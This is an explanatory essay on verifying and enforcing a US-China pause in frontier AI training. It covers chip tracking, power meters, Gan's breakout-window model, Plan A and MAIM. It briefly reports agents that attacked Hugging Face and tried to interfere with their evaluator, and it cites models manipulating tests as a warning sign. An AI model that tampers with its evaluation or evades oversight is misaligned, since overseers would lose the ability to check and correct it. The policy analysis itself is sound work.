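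Fithian also says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, a secret training run would be easier to hide among declared chips in the United States than in China, and China would have more reason than the United States to worry about gaps in the inspections.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other if either might cheat using all the resources of a state. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They suggest tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow, secret sites may be hard to spot, and developers are getting better at training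 one model across many sites.

The simplest method is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could do this immediately if they allowed access. A less intrusive method is for each chip to report its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. If a reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within about 150 km of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better protection before governments could rely on this method.

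Registering new chips is easier than finding those already sold. Fithian points out that companies keep extensive records when they buy expensive equipment, partly to deduct the cost from their taxes. These records should reveal most of the chips that ordinary companies own, but they are less helpful for finding chips held by smugglers or a secret government programme. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* repeated a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers had moved 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips. The claim is unconfirmed, but even a tenth of that number would be enough for a training run the size of Astra's.

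A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. After the United States tightened its export rules in 2023, many Chinese developers rented computing power in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia (The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore treats a chip's location, user and use as separate things to verify, and describes methods for all three that governments could introduce in about a year. The methods are meant for enforcing American export controls, but they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

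Hidden sites are the hardest to count, because inspectors cannot visit a place they do not know about. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which introduces a July 2026 paper, estimates that a pause could be enforced as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022 that researchers use as a unit of compute. With cooling, 10,000 of them draw between 10 and 15 megawatts, as much as a large factory. Satellites and electricity records might reveal a new site of that size, but a government could put the chips inside an existing factory or divide them among several buildings. A caveat in the paper itself is that deliberate concealment may raise the threshold. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to watch even fairly small data centres.

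### Checking what the chips run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can ask the owner for a record of every job and repeat a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match. The sample can be small. If 4% of the jobs in the record are false and inspectors repeat 100 chosen at random, they have a 98% chance of picking at least one false entry. But repeating a job means giving inspectors the code and data, so both sides would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order. The same trade-off between transparency and security obstructed arms control.

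An owner could also do the declared work honestly and train a model in the time left over. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets demanding standards for catching this. Its author would be confident that checks on inference (running a finished model for its users) substantially slowed training only if at least one of these conditions held:

- the owner could prove what more than 95% of the computation was for;
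- the chips' memory were wiped every few minutes, so that a training run could not build on its earlier progress;
- inspectors recomputed the chips' outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for carrying hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them.

Measuring electricity reveals much less about the owner's work. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and then start the next step, which gives their power use a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when the owner hides the training among declared inference. Only varying the amount of real work in each step weakened the detector. Even then, a test applied over a long run caught most of the disguised runs within a day. Inspectors can check this test as often as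 they like without raising the rate of false alarms.

This result is more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024, when they thought a determined state could probably defeat checks based on power use. But it applies to chips that train in step, and a state might find a less regular way to train. Meters also can't help at sites that inspectors haven't found.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the links between chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange gradients, the lists of numbers used to adjust it, while chips answering a user only need to send out text. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, a full set of gradients at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, which would take about 4.4 hours to send over a link of 1 gigabit per second. The same link could carry millions of words of text every second. Inspectors could therefore let a group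 of 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, so that the group could serve customers but not join a large training run efficiently. This needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. It would be less effective if developers learned to train with much less frequent or more compressed exchanges.

Inspectors can also gather evidence by interviewing staff, and governments can protect and reward whistleblowers, who can report on almost any kind of violation. Defectors exposed Taiwan's plutonium work and the Soviet germ weapons programme when other methods had failed, though the Soviet programme had been running for more than fifteen years by then. An AI project that used models to do much of its research would need fewer staff, so there would be fewer people who might report a violation.

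| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registration | Could start now for new chips | Smuggled chips and those already sold |
| Inspection of data centres | Could start now, with access | Exposes secrets; misses hidden sites |
| Location signals from chips | Possible, but most chips need better security | A stolen key allows a false location |
| Power meters | Successful in research | Irregular training; undeclared sites |
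| Satellites | In use | Cannot see what a data centre is running |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs small changes to hardware | Training methods that exchange less data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Could start now | Fear of punishment; may come too late |

Scher and Thiergart concluded that most of the technical methods needed years of development, but that more physical access could often take their place. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this further by proposing inspectors inside the developers' offices. They would check whether the jobs using the most compute were meant to improve capabilities, and limit how long AI agents could work without supervision. This could begin soon because it relies on people rather than new hardware, but a government would have to admit its rival's inspectors to its most valuable companies.

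IFP, the Washington think tank behind some of ChinaTalk's estimates, recommended in August 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Preparing them would shorten the wait if the two governments later wanted a pause, without committing either to one.

### Replacing chips that can train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, proposed enforcing a pause through hardware. Governments would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but still allow inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The pause could last about ten years.

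The new chips would restrict the operations that training requires but running a finished model does not. Some of these chips could have a single approved model built into their circuits. Companies already make such chips, but few customers want them because a better model soon makes the built-in one outdated. The chips would stay useful for years if no new frontier models were arriving.

The plan has three parts:

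- Governments register existing training chips and use inspections and technical checks to make sure that nobody trains frontier models on them.
- Factories switch to inference-only chips, and the old chips go out of use as the new ones replace them.
- Governments monitor chip factories and control the sale of the machines and materials needed to make training chips.

Researchers could keep some training chips in internationally supervised centres for declared scientific work.

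The plan's strength comes mostly from the supply chain. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen note that ASML buys the mirrors for its most advanced machines from a single German company, Zeiss. One machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Holliday told Nautilus that they had studied only a pause that the United States and China would both want if each could be confident the other was pausing. Fithian thinks China would find it very hard to build a complete supply chain in secret, though a superpower that openly refused to join could eventually build one.

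The plan would also address the risk of a developer with idle chips restarting training within days. Once the old chips were gone, a country that wanted to cheat would first have to make new ones, which would give its rival much longer to notice. Until they were gone, the plan would depend on the same inspections as any other pause. The three Berkeley authors admit that it might fail without a thorough census of existing chips.

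They raise other objections themselves. American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience to keep to the agreement, and the companies that own the approved models could become monopolists unless governments regulate them. More efficient training methods would make cheating easier to hide.

China might also object to who controls the supply chain. ASML and Zeiss are in the Netherlands and Germany, both American allies, so if the agreement collapsed, the United States could probably start making training chips again sooner than China. Chinese officials, who already object to American export controls, would have reason to think the plan puts China at a permanent disadvantage. China refines much of the world's supply of rare earths, which the plan would also control, but this would be more likely to slow the United States than to stop it.

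Another objection is that models may keep improving on chips that cannot train them. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that AI laws relied on the assumption that better models come from bigger training runs. Companies were already turning to methods that let a finished model reason for longer before answering. Somala made a similar point in *Ban the H20* in March 2025, well before the chip plan. Models that reason at length can write new training data, and agents can work on long tasks, including AI research. During a pause, inference-only chips could therefore produce data and algorithms useful to anyone who later broke the pause.

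Large training runs still matter. OpenAI needed a huge one for Astra, and Anthropic postponed its next model by delaying pre-training. In an inference-only world, AI would probably keep improving, but more slowly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), also by MIRI researchers, adds that if dangerous models already exist, governments would have to restrict how people run them, since limits on training would come too late.

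### How long a rival has to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan asks whether inspections that can eventually catch a cheat would do so in time. Gan models a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The pause begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI.

The follower advances in two ways, through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. This is the effect that ChinaTalk compared to drafting in cycling. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower gets closer to a leader that has stopped. If both forces kept a constant strength, the follower would catch up after

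T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With no diffusion, a six-month lead lasts six months. If diffusion at first supplies 3.9 times as much progress as own research, the same lead lasts about 12 months. In Gan's full version, where research also speeds up over time, diffusion provides 81% of the follower's initial progress and the catch-up time is again 12 months.

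The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. It shrinks during a pause even if both sides obey, because they keep adding chips to serve customers. Under Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, a follower that starts cheating in the second year has far more chips to use than one that cheats on the first day, even though the gap between the two countries' models is the same.

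Gan then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. In his example, an agreement that holds is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but a cheat caught in time ends up in a race worth 1. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

3.2 − 2.2p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least about 32%. With a window of 12 months, inspectors can achieve this if they would on average take about 31 months to uncover a secret programme. The shorter the window, the faster they have to be.

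Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, they reach this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
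| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

By month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

Different terms and circumstances move the date a good deal.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
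| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a breakout must open a 12-month lead to be decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the agreement safer, and so more valuable, without making a breakout more attractive. In the example it cuts the risk of a catastrophe during the pause from 10% to 6.8%. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, which is a reason to develop power meters and similar tools before anyone signs an agreement. After month 31.8 of the 36-month pause, a cheat would not have time to catch up before the pause ended and the leader restarted.

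### What Gan assumes

These dates are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is calculated from those two figures, not measured. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the rate at which compute grows, and says that no evidence guides the value he puts on survival or on strategic control. In the main example, he also fixes the follower's time to respond to a cheating leader at 12 months, though that window would probably shrink too.

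The result also depends on what happens when a cheat catches up. Gan counts this as a decisive loss. But in his simulation, a leader that stayed idle until the scheduled restart would still reach the most advanced AI first, because the follower would have nobody left to learn from. A shrinking window also matters much less if a short lead cannot give anyone a military advantage.

Extreme danger gives rivals a reason to pause, but it can also make a pause harder to enforce. Gan's game gives a race a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, while his simulation of technical progress puts the chance at 80% if the race starts at the beginning of the pause. If governments believed the higher figure, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The threat would become believable after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation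 could be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

Monitoring that deters a cheat may still not reassure its rival. At the minimum level of monitoring in Gan's example, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. That level deters cheating only because the cheat stands to lose a valuable agreement, and a rival that doubted this reasoning would have little comfort. Holding the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would require monitoring about six times as intense. That is more than three times what either country would pay for in the example, which counts only the financial cost and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Governments that fear total defeat may be willing to pay much more than Gan assumes, but they would also want a breakout's chance of success to be well below 68%.

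If the chip plan stopped the number of chips able to train AI from growing, the response window would shrink much more slowly. But a government that had replaced its own training chips would need longer to restart training after catching a cheat, and in Gan's example a two-month delay ends cooperation eight months sooner. The government would probably want a reserve of training chips under joint guard, but a cheat could try to seize it.

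### Better algorithms and smaller training runs

All these methods depend on dangerous training needing many chips. Suppose a frontier run needs 100,000 H100s and inspectors can reliably find a hidden site with 10,000 or more. A country could then train in secret once algorithms become ten times as efficient. If efficiency doubles every year, this takes about 3.3 years. For the pause to last ten years, efficiency can double no faster than every three years. Developers would have fewer chips for experiments during a pause, which should slow these gains, but AI models running on inference-only chips could do work that speeds them up again.

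A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Algorithmic progress would also shorten Gan's window, because better methods speed up a secret programme much as extra chips do.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute, because progress in one can cancel out limits on another. But research is much harder to monitor than chips. Any restriction would have to distinguish dangerous work from ordinary computer science. Inspectors would depend heavily on interviews, whistleblowers and records of large experiments, and would learn more of a company's secrets than inspectors who only count chips.

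A pause would be easier to police if it began earlier. *AI Breakout Time* applies the reasoning behind the Iran deal's one-year response window. Existing models already help to build their successors, so each step towards dangerous capabilities takes less time than the one before. The more capable the models a pause allows, the less time there is to stop a breakout. Under Gan's assumptions, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, but the second half of that progress takes only about three months. Two countries that paused at the halfway point would therefore have very little time to catch each other cheating. The drawback of an earlier pause is that researchers would learn less about the dangers from weaker models, as Amodei said of a pause in 2023.

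## Proposed agreements and the assurances they offer

A government considering a pause will want to know what protects it if its rival cheats and what it gains if everyone complies. Researchers at MIRI propose that everyone stop at once, with pressure on countries that refuse. The AI Futures Project would have the United States and China pause briefly, then advance together while inspecting each other. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang would rely on threats of sabotage. Others propose less ambitious measures, such as agreed warning signs or limits on military AI. They all expect the United States and China to keep distrusting each other, and their proposals differ mainly in what would substitute for trust.

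### A halt for everyone

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. The halt could last for decades, until developers know how to build superintelligence safely. The draft agreement limits the total number of calculations in each training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

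| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed |

The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as it allows. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves half that speed in training, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 560,000 chip-hours, and a run the size of Astra's takes about 360 million.

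Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same speed, they would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper one. A small owner could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed but would struggle to train anything prohibited. The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to monitor.

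This would address the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first, since both countries would stop and each could check the other with its own intelligence services instead of relying on an international inspector of the kind the Soviet Union distrusted in 1946. The draft also covers third countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

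Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused could face export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of their AI projects. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council governing the agreement, so other countries would have to trust two rivals to keep sharing access and to use force only against real violations. Petrovics's findings on nuclear programmes suggest that offering lasting access would work better than the threats, which might frighten a government into hiding its chips.

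The draft has less to offer American officials who see their country's lead as its main protection. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up that lead under the agreement and might expose secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to escape human control. A government that shares this belief is in a trust game, and good monitoring might be all the reassurance it needs. But a government that doubts the danger would still want to race against a paused rival, and nothing in the agreement would compensate it for stopping. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

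### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a shorter halt followed by a joint restart. It presents a scenario in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as they normally would. Its recommended course, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without worrying that the other was cutting corners and racing ahead.

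The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China might accept the agreement because it has the same reasons as the United States to fear losing control of AI, and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. In his view, the United States would accept because it could not slow down safely alone.

Both countries would declare their chips and move them to data centres that the other could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. In a country with 1 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 15,000, enough for a sizeable secret training run. The plan relies on a secret project being slow. The forecasters estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and by then the open projects should be far ahead.

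Training would resume under a limit on capabilities that both countries would raise at the same rate. Companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but keep the models' weights secret, because a secret project could use them to catch up. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth, though they would have little say in decisions.

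The dates in this table come from a summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

| Stage | What protects each side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2029: both halt new frontier training | Declared chips and inspections | The monitoring equipment is still being developed |
| 2030: training resumes | Audited data centres, published research and a shared limit | Hidden chips |
| 2035: both pause at the level of top human experts | The same checks, and the threat of destroying data centres | A broken deal would lead to a much faster race |
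| 2040: AI systems take control of key institutions | Systems that refuse, for example, to launch nuclear weapons in a coup | Depends on having solved the safety problem |

If researchers have not solved the safety problem by 2040, the pause can continue.

The threat to destroy data centres is meant to remove the benefit of breaking the deal. An unofficial *Executive summary* quotes the scenario's proposal to put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Both countries would then have roughly the compute they had before the deal.

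Tom Davidson doubts that either government would carry this out. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the plan to halting a fire at a city's gates while filling the city with dry wood. The deal holds back algorithms but lets compute grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. So a burst that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (365/25 days) and less than a day in 2040 (365/625 days). One reader replied that this can't be right because some experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how many chips are available. But even if the true figure were a few months, a government would have little time to detect the breach, decide what to do and act.

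A country that caught the other cheating would also have good reasons to hesitate before carrying out its threat. By the 2030s, the threat would have to cover chip factories and robots as well, since the cheat could otherwise rebuild quickly. Carrying it out would therefore wreck much of the world economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because punishing the United States would leave China much weaker in the race that followed. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have less than twice China's compute in 2040 under the deal, but about ten times as much if both lost their new data centres and fell back on the chips they had kept in storage. Davidson also worries that the deal could collapse without anyone destroying anything, which would leave China much closer to the United States than it would have been without the plan.

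He suggests pausing the growth of compute instead, and letting algorithms improve slowly. A broken deal would then be less explosive. But new algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and they may produce models whose reasoning people can't read.

Other critics object to the plan's politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal because it details how to make compute visible but has no procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two countries would have to agree every year on how far to raise the limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that he imagines hundreds of officials in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. But the United States and the Soviet Union had a common enemy, and their cooperation ended soon after its defeat.

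*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the scenario treats a shared interest as a bargain that both sides have reason to keep. It reports that individual authors behind the plan give it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening and a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the risk is constant, that is about 6% a year.

The authors argue that this fragility favors their plan over a long halt, which they call Plan S. They expect any deal to fail eventually, so they want to use the time before then to build AI that can help with safety research. Someone who thinks a deal could last for decades, or that even human-level AI is too dangerous, should prefer the long halt, which the authors also consider a serious option.

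Plan A would reassure a country that fears being left behind more than the MIRI draft would, because it provides for AI development to restart and for the results to be shared. It would be less reassuring to a country that fears the deal will collapse. Neither country has to trust the other's promises about its training runs, but each has to believe that its rival would destroy a cheating country's data centres, even though the rival would suffer greatly for doing so.

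### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring states from racing to build superintelligence by making success unlikely. They argue that a state that built it would endanger other states whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Those states therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by hacking its training runs or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and claim that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

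The strategy is meant to make this situation more predictable. Governments would tell each other which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside. The main activity to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. The strategy also includes keeping chips away from terrorists and building more chips at home, so it allows ordinary competition to continue.

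*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics, including Iskander Rehman and colleagues, who argued that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state values winning at 10 and the resources it needs to try at 1. If sabotage only ends the project, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of working. If rivals would follow successful sabotage with further losses worth 5, any chance above 60% is enough to deter the state.

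Hendrycks and Khoja similarly reply that rivals could escalate. They also argue that the threat would be useful even against a determined racer, which would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it kept racing anyway, everyone would have clear evidence of its intentions.

The critics also think sabotage would be hard to time. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would give rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months or years. Other critics warn that poor intelligence could lead to a premature attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states in such a race would be tempted to attack whether or not anyone had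 announced a policy of deterrence.

That is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that the proposed measures would reduce it. A threat restrains a state only if the state expects to be safe when it complies. American threats to allies that wanted nuclear weapons also depended on this condition. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about what would trigger an attack, noting that nobody has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be before the United States retaliated. But unlike attacking a power grid, using AI to help with AI research is already ordinary work at the leading companies, so a vague line could leave a developer unsure whether stopping short of full automation would protect it.

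It is also unclear whether states would leave their projects exposed. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: making them hard to attack, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring or rewarding the potential attacker. A frightened state might well begin by hardening and hiding its data centres, which would make its rivals more suspicious. It would also struggle to threaten retaliation for a cyberattack if it could not tell who was responsible.

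In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the end of 2026, the comparison was less encouraging, because the strikes had left other governments unable to locate Iran's enriched uranium. A state whose data centres had been bombed could save copies of its models more easily than Iran could move uranium, and might continue developing them on hidden chips.

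MAIM gives a state some protection from a rival's breakthrough without requiring it to trust the rival's promises. But each side still fears the other's sabotage, and has to trust the other to judge the evidence correctly and go no further than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will push governments towards inspections and formal agreements. MAIM would then be a way to enforce an agreement, but both sides would still have to want its terms.

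### Sharing benefits and safety research

Promising the losers of a race a share of the benefits would make losing less harmful, and in the two-state worked example, this was enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. But the promise is hard to believe if the winner only has to share the benefits after it has won, when nobody can force it to. Plan A partly avoids this problem by giving other countries access to each new model as it arrives. A government that lost access would know at once and could stop cooperating.

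Sharing models alone would not prevent one country from outgrowing another. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so after ten years the ratio of the American economy to China's has risen about ninefold ((2.5/2)^10 ≈ 9.3), and the United States could easily crush China. Plan A therefore has countries limit their growth to one doubling a year and confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that their rivals can monitor. Governments would accept foreign inspectors in the most productive parts of their economies, a much greater intrusion than the Soviet Union accepted at one missile factory.

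Joint work on safety requires less of governments, which can take part without trusting each other very far. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) discusses leaders' summits that include AI, and informal talks that include companies and technical experts. Such contacts could reduce the fear that a rival will cause an accident through carelessness. In Gan's model, matching the leader's safety research also prolonged a pause by more than six months. But shared safety methods do not reduce the threat from a rival that is careful but hostile, and they may help it build a more reliable weapon.

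### Agreed warning signs

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments agree in advance on when to slow or stop AI development, since they are unlikely to agree on how fast it should go. Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. She thinks the two countries can share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe even if they disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI.

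Her warning signs include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in the use of compute;
- methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing.

If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, developers would have to slow or pause certain steps before reaching it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, and wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that keeping the agreement makes sense.

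A government could sign this more readily than a halt because it would give up nothing until the signs appeared and would have some assurance that its rival would brake too. But the signs will usually appear first in the leading developer's models. If only that developer had to brake, followers could catch up, and if everyone had to, a follower would have to stop because of a model it didn't own. Someone also has to decide when a sign has appeared. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, which seems to fit Wagman's second sign, but the two governments responded with a channel for reporting incidents and no joint pause.

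The brake would therefore be automatic only if the governments had agreed on what to measure and who would measure it. Each government would have to trust the other's developers to report bad results, or both would have to admit evaluators who could find them. The agreement would also leave both sides free to race until they reached the threshold.

### Separating military from civilian AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI, because inspectors could not tell military from civilian systems without learning a country's secrets. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the difference visible. The cartel would set standards for military systems, such as separate hardware, special safety rules or watermarks that others could check. Companies might join to win government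 contracts or keep access to large markets.

This is an attempt to move AI into the bottom row of Jervis's table, where observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Rivals could then limit the uses they fear most, such as autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command, without slowing medical research. It would also give each side something to check under the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

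It would do much less about superintelligence. A general model that can design medicines may also be able to design weapons, and labeling its hardware as civilian would not stop the owner from using it for that. The cartel would have to trust its members not to move civilian models into military service in a crisis, when they would have the most reason to do so.

### The case for going faster

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that slowing down could make relations worse. She thinks the most dangerous period is before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do or intend to do. They may overreact to a project that is less advanced than it looks. A faster and more open race would shorten this period and give governments a common understanding of the risks. Once the technology existed, it might also help them predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

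The missile gap gives Kreps's argument some support, and a long pause could similarly leave each government wondering for years what the other was doing in secret. But the United States corrected its estimates of Soviet missiles by using satellites, not by building its own missiles faster. Governments could have the openness Kreps wants without rapid AI development, and Plan A tries to provide it by making companies publish their research.

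Miles Brundage, who takes the opposite view in his own chapter, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will become more serious as AI improves. Speed may also make openness less likely, because companies in a close race have more reason to hide their methods.

Clear information could also give a government a stronger reason to attack, for example if it learned that its rival was a few months from a decisive advantage. Kreps's argument is therefore most convincing if advanced AI turns out not to threaten nuclear deterrence, as Fearon expects, because governments could then find out sooner that they had less to fear. If Fearon is wrong, they would learn that their fears were justified and have less time to respond. A faster race would also leave less time to learn how to control the systems, and the danger of losing control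 does not depend on what rivals know about each other.
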